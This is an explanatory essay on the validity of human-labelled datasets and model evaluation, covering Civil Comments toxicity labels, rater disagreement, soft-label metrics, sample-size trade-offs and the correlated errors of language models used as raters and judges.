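Civil Comments was a commenting platform for news sites that shut down in 2017. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, had crowd workers label about 1.8 million of its comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic".

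Three to ten people rated most comments in Jigsaw's dataset, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The documentation for *Civil Comments*, Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, gives each comment's toxicity score as the fraction of raters who called it toxic. For a public competition, Jigsaw labeled a comment toxic if its score was at least 0.5 and non-toxic otherwise.

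"At least half" is a slightly weaker requirement than a majority, and the difference matters when there are few raters. Suppose 40% of potential raters would call a comment toxic. With five raters, the comment is labeled toxic 32% of the time. With four, a 2–2 tie is enough, so it is labeled toxic 52% of the time. Two equally toxic comments can therefore have quite different chances of being labeled toxic because one had an extra rater.

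The usual checks on construct validity raise further questions about these labels.

Content validity requires the codebook to cover what matters about toxicity and leave out what doesn't. Checking this would mean asking moderators, commenters and people who are often attacked to review the definition and a sample of difficult comments. One problem is that raters judge whether a comment would make "someone" want to leave, while VentureBeat describes the score as a guide to how likely an individual is to find the comment toxic. A vicious remark about a small minority clearly meets the definition, even if most readers would stay. If seven out of ten raters think somebody would leave, it doesn't follow that 70% of people would find the comment toxic.

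According to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, when a comment was a reply, raters also couldn't see what it was replying to. "You would know" might be a compliment or an insult, depending on what came before. Agreement among raters wouldn't reveal this problem, just as it wouldn't for the sarcastic comment shown without its photograph.

**Convergent evidence.** The labels should match other sound measures of the same construct. The original data include civility ratings from the platform's own commenters. These would be a useful comparison because they come from different people answering a different question.

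In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had 25,500 of the comments rated again by three groups: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Each group gave five ratings per comment. On just over 12% of comments, the African American group's average toxicity rating differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The figure for the LGBTQ group was almost the same. The differences went in both directions. Of the comments with these differences, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal.

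Some of that 12% must be chance. If 40% of people would call a comment "toxic" and the rest "not toxic", two groups of five drawn from the same population would differ by at least a point about 10% of the time. The rate would be lower for less divisive comments. The overall differences between the groups were small. The third group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's, and not significantly different from the African American group's. All three groups also used the same definition, so even perfect agreement couldn't have shown that the definition was a good one. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that if two tools for predicting reoffending both count arrests as crimes, their scores will match because they share that error.

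Comparison with other benchmarks also gives little support for the validity of the Civil Comments labels. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. They placed Civil Comments under "safety detection", with other benchmarks that test whether models can recognise unsafe text. The correlations between rankings in this category varied widely and were often near or below zero. The low correlations may reflect the category's mix of rude comments and dangerous instructions rather than a problem with the labels. Desai and colleagues warn against treating low correlations between safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction.

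Discriminant evidence would show that toxicity labels don't simply track something else, such as swearing, unpopular opinions or the mention of a particular group. In Borkan's data, 8% of all comments are labeled toxic, compared with 28% of comments that mention homosexuality. The difference could reflect real abuse, since gay people are frequent targets online, or raters' reactions to the topic, or both. To find out, researchers could show raters pairs of comments that differ only in the group they mention. They could also check whether toxicity scores track the "disagree" clicks the platform recorded.

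Borkan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on classifiers, using short artificial comments that were clearly toxic or clearly harmless. An early version of Jigsaw's Perspective model usually gave harmless comments containing the word "homosexual" higher toxicity scores than toxic comments about other groups. A later version mostly corrected this. The test shows how easily a toxicity score can reflect a comment's topic instead of its toxicity, but it doesn't show whether the topic also influenced human raters. For their main analysis of real comments, Borkan and colleagues had to assume that the human labels were reliable, which they describe as a significant assumption.

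The definition implies that toxic comments drive people away. A researcher could test this by comparing similar discussions to see whether people post less after a comment that raters called toxic. The data include timestamps and show which comment each reply answers, but they contain no user IDs, so a researcher can't tell whether a particular person left. They also don't record readers who leave without ever commenting. Borkan's paper tests how well classifiers reproduce the labels, not whether the labeled comments drive people away. Without evidence about who leaves, the part of the definition about leaving rests on the raters' guesses.

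If a website trains a filter on the labels, the filter's mistakes will affect real people. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Checking for such effects would require a trial on a working website, with separate error rates for different groups of commenters and a way for them to appeal. The dataset can't supply these error rates because it labels the identities mentioned in comments, not those of the commenters. Its labels could also hide the problem, because a filter that reproduced the raters' prejudices would match their labels and look accurate. On the causal account of validity, these effects have no bearing on what the labels measure, but a website would still need to know about them before using the filter.

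### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language model benchmarks attempt this kind of argument. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept, plus two others. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 papers, kept 445, and answered a list of questions about each. For most papers, one expert did the main coding, and a second converted the answers into standard categories.

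According to the review, 78.2% of papers defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. The appendix, which counts answers for all the papers, lists 225 as contested, 203 as widely agreed and 27 as having no definition. Only 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

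Most benchmarks (81.3%) scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key. Language models acted as judges in 17.1% and people gave ratings in 13.0%, though few benchmarks relied on either alone. These figures probably understate how much the scores depend on human judgment, because the key may itself consist of majority labels. The codebook has no question about how a benchmark's makers combined their raters' answers, but Bean and colleagues recommend that scores for subjective labels reflect the variation between raters instead of reducing it to a single answer.

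The review is itself a labelling project, and its own agreement figures are revealing. Two experts separately coded 46 of the papers. Across 30 questions, they agreed 68.1% of the time on average, with a Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.52, which Bean and colleagues take as support for the overall reliability of their coding. But the average hides large differences:

| Question | Agreement | Brennan–Prediger kappa |
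|---|---|---|
| Does the task look like a plausible measure? | 95% | 0.93 |
| Do the claims fit the definition? | 93% | 0.85 |
| Do the authors assess their benchmark's validity? | 54% | 0.31 |
| Is the definition contested? | 49% | 0.32 |
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 54% | 0.07 |

The review's headline figures on definitions come from its least reliable answers. The experts agreed on whether a paper gave a definition only slightly more often than they would have by tossing coins. They agreed on whether the definition was contested 49% of the time, while two people answering at random in the review's overall proportions would have agreed about 45% of the time. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the experts' disagreement about whether a definition is there makes it easy to believe the broader finding that many benchmarks measure vaguely defined things.

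Even the high agreement figures may be little better than chance. Across the whole review, the experts judged that a paper's claims fitted its definition 435 times and that they didn't 18 times. If the double-coded papers had similar proportions, chance agreement would be about 92%, and Cohen's kappa would be close to zero.

### What agreement adds to the case

A kappa of 0.9 supports a claim such as "these raters apply this codebook consistently". Concluding that "these comments are toxic" requires further premises, which depend on what the label is supposed to record.

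A label that records a breach of a written rule is valid only if the raters followed the rule rather than a shortcut, such as looking for swear words, and the rule covers what the dataset claims to measure. High agreement is useful evidence that the raters followed the rule, because someone applying a clear rule at random would not agree with the others. The evidence is stronger if the raters differ in background and training, since they are less likely to share the same shortcut.

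Rater agreement alone does not establish that a label is valid. If the label is meant to measure how a population reacts, the raters must also have answered honestly and form a suitable sample of that population. If it is meant to measure what is harmful or unfair, they must also be good judges of harm and unfairness, which no level of agreement can show.

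## Scoring an AI model against raters who disagree

When researchers score a model against majority labels, they give a mistake on an item that splits the raters the same weight as a mistake on an item that nearly all raters label the same way. Giving these mistakes different weights can change which of two models scores higher.

Suppose a platform tests three models on whether ten comments are offensive. Among human raters, 90% answer "yes" for each of five clear comments and 60% answer "yes" for each of five contested ones. The majority label is therefore "yes" for all ten. Model A answers "no" to one clear comment, model B answers "yes" to everything, and model C answers "no" to two contested comments.

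| Model | Departures from the majority | Accuracy against the majority | Average agreement with individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one clear comment | 90% | 67% |
| B | none | 100% | 75% |
| C | two contested comments | 80% | 71% |

Model A scores higher than model C against the majority but lower against individual raters. On the clear comment, A's answer matches 10% of raters instead of 90%, a loss of 80 points. Each of C's departures from the majority loses only 20 points, because its answer matches 40% of raters instead of 60%. One mistake on a clear comment therefore lowers the score as much as four on contested ones. Model B comes first on both measures, and no model that has to answer yes or no could score above 75% against individual raters.

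### One rater at a time

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose choosing between these scores by asking whether each item has an objectively correct answer and, if it does, whether a mistake is equally harmful on obvious and borderline items.

If there is no objectively correct answer, one recommended approach is to score the model against each rater separately and average the scores. The average estimates how often a randomly chosen person would agree with the model. Even one random rater per item gives the right figure on average, and more raters make the estimate less dependent on chance.

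They recommend the same method, as a practical choice, when correct answers exist but obvious mistakes are worse than subtle ones. For example, a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have. The missed tumour harms the patient equally in both cases, so someone who takes the patient's side should compare the model with the truth, which a biopsy can establish.

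A model's score against majority labels from small panels also depends on the size of the panel. If random panels of five labelled the ten comments, model A would match 74% of their majority labels on average and model C 76%. C would still lead with panels of nine, but A would lead with panels of 11. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which scoring two models against the majority of three raters, instead of against individual raters, reverses their order. 90% of raters answer "yes" to 35% of the items, and 30% answer "yes" to the rest. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with individual raters 51% of the time, and one that always answers "no" agrees 49% of the time. Against the majority of three raters, the figures are 48% and 52%.

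These reversals also occur with real data. *Beyond correlation* (2024) reports that, where people were uncertain, the ranking of models used to grade text changed when a single rater replaced the human majority as the reference.

However, averaging over raters doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example, a comment offends 90% of the group it targets and 20% of everyone else. A model that answers "not offensive" agrees with 73% of the population but only 10% of the targeted group. Resnick and colleagues suggest scoring the model separately for each group when groups differ systematically. A high average, like any count of votes, doesn't make a model right about a normative feature.

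### When a correct answer exists but nobody has it

In the remaining case, the task has correct answers and all mistakes are equally harmful, but there is no answer key. Researchers have to use raters' labels instead, and they can't work out a model's true accuracy from its score against those labels.

Suppose raters label 100 news reports according to whether a bill has passed, and 90 of the labels are correct. A perfect model disagrees with the ten wrong labels, so it scores 90% against them all. Another model repeats the raters' ten mistakes and makes ten more of its own. It also scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%. To tell the models apart, a researcher who knows that the labels are 90% accurate would also need to know how often each model repeats the raters' mistakes. A model trained on similar raters' labels may well repeat many of them.

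Scoring a model against raters can understate its accuracy even when the raters agree closely. Resnick and colleagues consider a model that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently of the raters. When the raters have an "almost perfect" kappa of 0.82, the model agrees with a single rater only 94% of the time. When their kappa is 0.25, it agrees with a single rater 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time.

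Larger panels bring these scores closer to the truth, but the scores can still rank two models in the wrong order. In another of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "yes" for three fifths of the items. Raters find a third of those easy (96% answer "yes") and the rest very hard (54%). For the remaining items, the correct answer is "no", and 90% of raters give it. One model is right on 74% of all items and the other on 64%, mostly because the better model does better on the hard items.

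| Reference | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 64% |
| One rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority of three raters | 63.1% | 63.3% |

Going from one rater to three makes the labels on the easier items much more accurate, but accuracy on the hard items rises only from 54% to 56%. The worse model does better on the items where the correct answer is "no", so it gains more from the change. By the same arithmetic, a panel of five also puts the models in the wrong order, but a panel of seven puts them in the right one. The gaps are tiny, and the example shows only that a larger panel doesn't guarantee the right order.

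Resnick and colleagues advise getting correct answers for at least a sample of items. They think few tasks make this impossible, because objective facts usually become known eventually. Language tasks may be an exception. Kruger's team used telephone conversations, for example, and nobody can go back and ask the speakers which of their questions were rhetorical.

### How many raters a model is worth

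A score of 71% means little without knowing how well people would do. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare a model with panels of raters. They set aside one rater's labels, then measure how well panels of different sizes, from one other rater upward, predict them. A "power curve" plots the score against panel size. The model's "rater equivalence" is the size of the smallest panel that predicts the same labels at least as well as the model does.

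They prefer to score predictions by cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the predicted probability of the label the rater chose. Lower scores are better, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A prediction of 90% "yes" scores 0.11 if the rater answers "yes" and 2.30 if the rater answers "no".

The method must also convert the panel's votes into a probability. If two raters answer "yes" and one answers "no", it looks up other items with the same votes. If the next rater answered "yes" on 90% of those items, the panel's prediction is 90%. Combining the votes badly makes the model look better than it is. In one case study, the images' vote counts on Reddit predicted which of two images people preferred about as well as 2.39 raters did. When the panel's raw vote shares were used as its predictions, the same Reddit counts appeared to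 predict as well as 11.41 raters.

Another case study used Wikipedia comments that 10 to 20 people had each checked for personal attacks. An early classifier from Jigsaw was equivalent to 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after the team adjusted its probabilities to match how often raters reported an attack. The classifier's original developers had estimated that it was equivalent to between three and five raters, but they scored it against a ten-rater majority and on a sample with more comments from blocked users. The 7.63 figure is imprecise because the power curve is nearly flat at that point, so a small change in the classifier's score would change the figure by several raters.

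A classifier for the credibility of news events had a rater equivalence of only 0.48, meaning it predicted people's judgments as well as one could by asking a single rater about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest.

Rater equivalence measures how well a model predicts additional labels from the same pool of raters. If most of the pool would miss a slur that only members of one forum recognise, a model could have a rater equivalence of seven and still miss it.

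### Scoring a predicted split

A model can also predict how raters will divide instead of giving one answer. Researchers then compare its probabilities with the soft label, the full distribution of raters' labels for an item. If h is the share of raters who chose a label and p is the probability the model gave it, the cross-entropy for the item is

H(h, p) = −Σ h · ln p, summed over the labels.

This is the same number one would get by scoring the prediction against each rater separately and averaging, so it applies the advice of Resnick's team to models that give probabilities. Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy above zero when raters disagree. Subtracting that minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

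KL(h, p) = Σ h · ln(h/p)

KL divergence is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that even one rater chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

JSD(h, p) = ½ KL(h, m) + ½ KL(p, m)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. Nie and colleagues used its square root as their main measure for ChaosNLI because it is bounded and symmetric.

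Suppose 62% of raters choose entailment for a pair of sentences, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction. Three models make these predictions, in the same order:

| Prediction | Top label matches the majority | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62%, 25%, 13% | yes | 0.91 | 0 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | yes | 1.76 | 0.17 |
| 40%, 45%, 15% | no | 1.01 | 0.04 |

The last prediction has the wrong top label but scores better on both soft measures than the confident prediction with the right top label. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to predict how people will split, but less sense if someone will act only on the top label.

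*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar reversal with real models. Kohli trained one version of a language model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its full label distributions. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 76.9% and 77.8% respectively. The version trained on distributions had a much lower KL divergence from the raters (0.136 against 0.226) but a higher calibration error (0.098 against 0.036).

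Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and the standard version defines "right" as matching the majority. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 62% whenever 62% of people choose it. Entailment is the majority label every time, so the model counts as right on 100% of these items with only 62% confidence. It scores as badly underconfident even though its probabilities match the raters exactly, because the majority label is the wrong reference for those probabilities.

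A model can also improve its soft score without learning which items divide people. Kohli trained other versions on majority labels with a little probability spread evenly over all the options. This cut KL divergence to as low as 0.175 by making the model less confident on every item. But the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement stayed at about 0.48, while training on the raters' actual label distributions raised it to 0.64. Researchers who want a model to flag contested items should report this correlation as well as a distance such as KL divergence.

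The distance between a model and human raters should also be compared with the distance among the human raters themselves. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.39 between a group of models and human raters. When the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two groups, the groups differed from each other nearly as much, by 0.35 on average. Single models did worse than the group of models, at 0.47 to 0.50.

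Researchers still differ in how they score models. Riedler and colleagues report both accuracy against the majority label and two distances between distributions. The organisers of a recurring competition on learning from disagreement once scored entries with both cross-entropy and F1, but *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that they have dropped scores against a single label. Entrants now predict either the distribution of labels or what each rater will choose. According to *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the competition uses Wasserstein distance for ratings on a numerical scale, which counts a prediction of 4 as closer to a rating of 5 than a prediction of 1 is. Plank considers it an open question which kind of evaluation suits which tasks.

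### Removing raters' slips from the score

Soft labels include raters' mistakes. Suppose every rater finds a post harmless but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The soft label is then 90% harmless and 10% hateful. A model that reproduces the misclick rate by predicting exactly this split has a cross-entropy of 0.33, which is better than the 0.47 of a model that is 99% sure the post is harmless.

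Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, add that a platform usually has to make one decision, either removing a comment or leaving it up. A model that perfectly predicts a 60–40 split gets the best possible soft score, yet at least 40% of people will disagree with whatever the platform does. The paper's method therefore estimates how many people would agree with the model's decision, after correcting for raters' slips.

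They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would choose most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. To estimate how often raters depart from it, they use cases in which somebody labelled an item twice. With two options, a rater who gives two different answers must have departed from their primary label exactly once. If the chance of a departure is f each time, the share of repeated labels that differ is

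r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

In the Civil Comments data, raters changed their answer 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic. That makes f about 18%. If s is the share of raters who chose "toxic", the formula for recovering a base rate from imperfect votes gives a corrected share of

(s − f)/(1 − 2f),

with anything below zero set to zero. A 60–40 split becomes about 65–35, because random slips pull any split towards 50–50. The researchers then draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected distribution and score the model's decision against each one.

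They applied this to an imaginary model that always gives the majority label, which would get a perfect score under ordinary evaluation. On Civil Comments, its precision was 0.77, meaning that raters agreed with 77% of its "toxic" decisions. Its recall was only 0.49, because about half of the "toxic" labels were on comments that most raters had called non-toxic, and the model misses these. On judging the credibility of climate articles, its accuracy was 62.6%. It did much better on tasks where people mostly agree, scoring 99.7% on choosing the sense of a word and 91.1% on naming the object in a photograph.

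A real toxicity model showed a similar drop. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and its recall from 0.83 to 0.50. ROC AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "toxic" case a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen "non-toxic" one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The majority-following model's accuracy is the highest any classifier could achieve, but its recall and ROC AUC are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. The real model's recall was slightly higher (0.499 against 0.494), and a model that flagged every comment would have a recall of 1. A model that ranks comments by the share of people who find them toxic can have a higher ROC AUC than one that only answers yes or no.

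The correction helps, but only partly. The team tested it on 577 comments that some raters had labelled at least three times, which gave a better estimate of those raters' primary labels. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on those labels, and ROC AUC 36% closer.

It can also erase a real minority. If one reader in ten finds a comment offensive and would say so every time, but f for similar comments is 10%, the formula reduces that minority's share to zero. A rater who gives different answers on different days may be torn and willing to accept either decision. The paper acknowledges that the method gives a model no credit for matching the less frequent answer.

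### How many raters and items a comparison needs

A researcher who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one person's label for each of 1,000 items, or 100 people's labels for each of 10 items. Studies from 2024 to 2026 give opposite advice about whether to favor more items or more raters per item.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated raters based on real datasets. They measured how reliably a statistical test could distinguish a model whose answers had the same distribution as the raters' from a slightly worse model. They mainly scored the models by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating of an item and the raters' mean rating. Five to ten raters per item were not enough for a reliable test, and even with 1,000 items it took at least 25 raters per item.

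The simulation treated every label as coming from a different person. In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampling real labels and tracking who gave each one. On DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error, and by the same amount for Jensen–Shannon distance. On a set of social media comments, the best number for mean absolute error rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of labels needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

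Tracking which rater gave each label matters because a strict rater is strict on every item. If the same 40 people judge every conversation, averaging out their strictness requires more people, not more conversations. A test that treats their labels as independent therefore overestimates how much evidence the labels provide.

These figures are of limited use for designing a test set. The smallest sufficient budget on DICES was 1,000 labels, so 100 raters per item would leave only ten conversations, far too few to cover what people ask a chatbot. A hundred was also the largest number of raters tested, so the best number could be higher. The worse model was easy to spot because the team had randomly altered 30% of its responses. When they altered 20%, it took 2,500 labels to separate the models reliably using mean absolute error, and even 50,000 weren't enough using accuracy against the plurality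 label.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion for translation. For the same number of ratings, one translator per document gave more stable rankings of translation systems than two translators on half as many documents. Three professional translators per document marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured stability by how often a repeated study would confirm the differences that the original study had found significant.

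Much of the conflict comes from the scores. Riley's team ranked systems by their average quality. If N is the number of items and K the number of raters per item, the random error in the difference between two systems' averages has a variance of roughly

I²/N + R²/(N · K),

where I is how much the difference varies between items and R is how much raters' judgments of an item vary. With a fixed budget, N · K is constant, so moving from two raters per item to one leaves the second term alone and halves the first.

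This formula leaves out lasting differences in strictness between raters. To deal with those, Riley's team recommends giving one rater every system's translation of the same document, so that a strict rater lowers every system's score. In the English–German data, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with assigning translations freely.

Mean absolute error behaves differently because it requires a good estimate for each item. Suppose 60% of people find a comment offensive, and a perfect model predicts 60%. With one rater, the recorded share is either 0% or 100%, so the model appears to be off by 48 points on average. A model that predicts 100% appears to be off by only 40 points, so it scores better. With five raters, the perfect model's apparent error falls to 17 points, while the other model's stays at 40. Adding more items with one rater each would only make the wrong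 ranking more certain.

The metric also mattered in the simulations by Homan and colleagues. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items helped more than adding raters. Kohli found that the number of labels needed for training similarly depends on what is measured. About ten labels per item gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but a model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about.

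Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not apply to untrained raters, or to studies that measure a system's absolute quality instead of its rank. They cite an earlier translation study, which found that it took at least 15 crowd-worker ratings to estimate an item's quality well.

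## Language models as raters and judges

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, mainly because they are cheap. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) estimate that a crowd worker would cost about $130 to label 1,000 social media posts, while the cheapest of their six models did it for five cents. Some researchers treat the majority label of several models as ground truth. Others use a single model, called an LLM judge, to rate texts or other models' outputs, and test its ratings against the majority label of several people.

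### Models that vote on the labels

In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz propose a protocol for text collections too large for people to label. The researcher turns a codebook into a prompt, has 10 to 15 models from different companies label every text, and checks that Krippendorff's alpha is above 0.6. The most common label for each text then stands in for ground truth. The researcher also calculates how often each model matched that label and how evenly the models split.

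They tried this with 11 models on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets that already had labels. For the last dataset, they compared a prompt that defined the categories with one that only named them.

| Task | Alpha among models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.90 | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 0.91 | 95.2% | 96.1% |
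| Type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 0.93 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Purpose of a scientific citation, with definitions | 0.68 | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| Purpose of a scientific citation, names only | 0.57 | 74.9% | 76.3% |

The vote was never the most accurate, but it always ranked second, third or fourth alongside the 11 models. That makes it useful when there is no answer key to show which model is best. Agreement among the models was a rougher guide to accuracy. Alpha was almost the same for news stories and film reviews, yet the vote was wrong more than twice as often on the news stories. Some of those errors may be differences of convention, since a story about a software company's profits could count as either business or technology.

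The protocol's check on individual models can also mislead. De-Marcos and colleagues suggest that low agreement with the vote can flag outliers and help decide which models to drop or give less weight. On news stories, this would have penalised the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked tenth of 11 in agreement.

Wang and colleagues used a similar vote to label 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 US election. Six models gave a yes-or-no answer for each of five categories, and 34 crowd workers did the same for 1,000 of the posts, with three workers per post. The team compared the majority vote of every possible trio of models with the workers' majority vote. Recall in this table is how often the models' majority placed a post in a category when the workers' majority did, averaged over the trios.

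| Category | Average kappa between models | Average kappa between workers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The high recall for speculation overstates the models' performance, because they applied that label freely, to between 33% and 59% of posts. Kappa between the models' majority and the workers' majority averaged only 0.31 for speculation, compared with 0.62 for conspiracy.

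The models missed about half of the posts that a majority of workers had marked as satire, though the paper's introduction gives a recall of 0.68, apparently for the best trio. The workers barely agreed with each other about satire, so another three might have marked quite different posts. The definition also mentioned internet memes, but both the models and the workers saw only text. Recall against these labels, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show how well the models recognise satire.

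Wang and colleagues report that about 60% of the posts received at least one label, and conclude that potentially harmful content is widespread. A post counts towards that figure if two of three models labelled it speculative or satirical. The models' labels can't establish that a political joke is potentially harmful, because the researchers decided that when they chose the categories.

### How many votes a panel of models is worth

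In every category, the models agreed with one another more than the workers did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic and stable labelling. But models that make the same mistakes would also agree, and shared mistakes violate the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires.

A formula from survey research shows how much shared errors cost. Record each model's result on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two models' results. If the models were independent, averaging n results would divide the variance by n. With correlated errors, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original value. The panel is therefore worth this many independent voters:

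effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent voters. Adding more models would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The same formula applies to people. In the earlier example where a fifth of the items misled most raters, r is about 0.19, so the 13 raters were equivalent to only about four independent ones.

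Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. Three of the four tests used items from ChaosNLI, an inference dataset with 100 human labels per item, and counted a model as wrong if its answer differed from the most common human label. In the fourth, RewardBench, models chose the better of two answers and were scored against a fixed answer key.

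| Test | Effective number of votes | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, mixed texts | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| ChaosNLI, photo captions | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| ChaosNLI, choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the mixed texts, nine models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would together have reached about 94% accuracy. The actual models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

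Choosing models from different companies did little to fix this. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Better aggregation didn't help much either. Dawid and Skene's algorithm lowered accuracy on the mixed texts to 70.7%, and weighting the models by their measured accuracy raised it only to 72.2%.

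Calling an answer "wrong" is debatable for many of these items, because Nie and colleagues chose them for the disagreement among people. If the models all used a stricter definition of entailment than ordinary readers, the resulting differences would be counted as shared errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number of independent voters was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on the ChaosNLI items. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so the comparison with the models is rough.

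*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found shared errors in a comparison of hundreds of models. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so in more than 99% of those cases. Pairs of more accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so panels of models may not become more independent as models improve. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that pattern, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

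In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This doesn't follow, since 15 random guesses would include the correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

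### Judges that must choose one answer

A researcher choosing an LLM to rate, say, the toxicity of a chatbot's replies usually has several people label a sample, takes the majority label for each item, and picks the model that matches those labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this method often picks the wrong model, because raters must choose one answer even when two seem reasonable.

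They contrast this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. For a question with the options "toxic" and "not toxic", a rater may accept only the first, only the second, or both. The two formats are linked by the equation

O = Fθ

where θ lists the share of raters with each response set, O lists the share who choose each option when they have to pick one, and F holds the probabilities of getting from one to the other. With two options, this comes down to

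share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + f × share accepting both

where f is how often a rater who accepts both answers chooses "toxic".

Suppose a group of people and two LLM judges rate the same comment. Each judge rates it many times, so its ratings form a distribution, as the group's do.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | f | Choose "toxic" | Accept "toxic" |
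|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 38% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 62% | 70% |
| Judge B | 38% | 62% | 0% | – | 38% | 38% |

Judge A and the human raters accept the same answers as reasonable for the comment. But when forced to choose one, judge A usually picks "toxic" and the raters usually pick "not toxic", so judge A's majority label is wrong by their standard. Judge B matches the raters' forced choices perfectly, although it never accepts both answers as reasonable. A researcher with only forced-choice data would select judge B.

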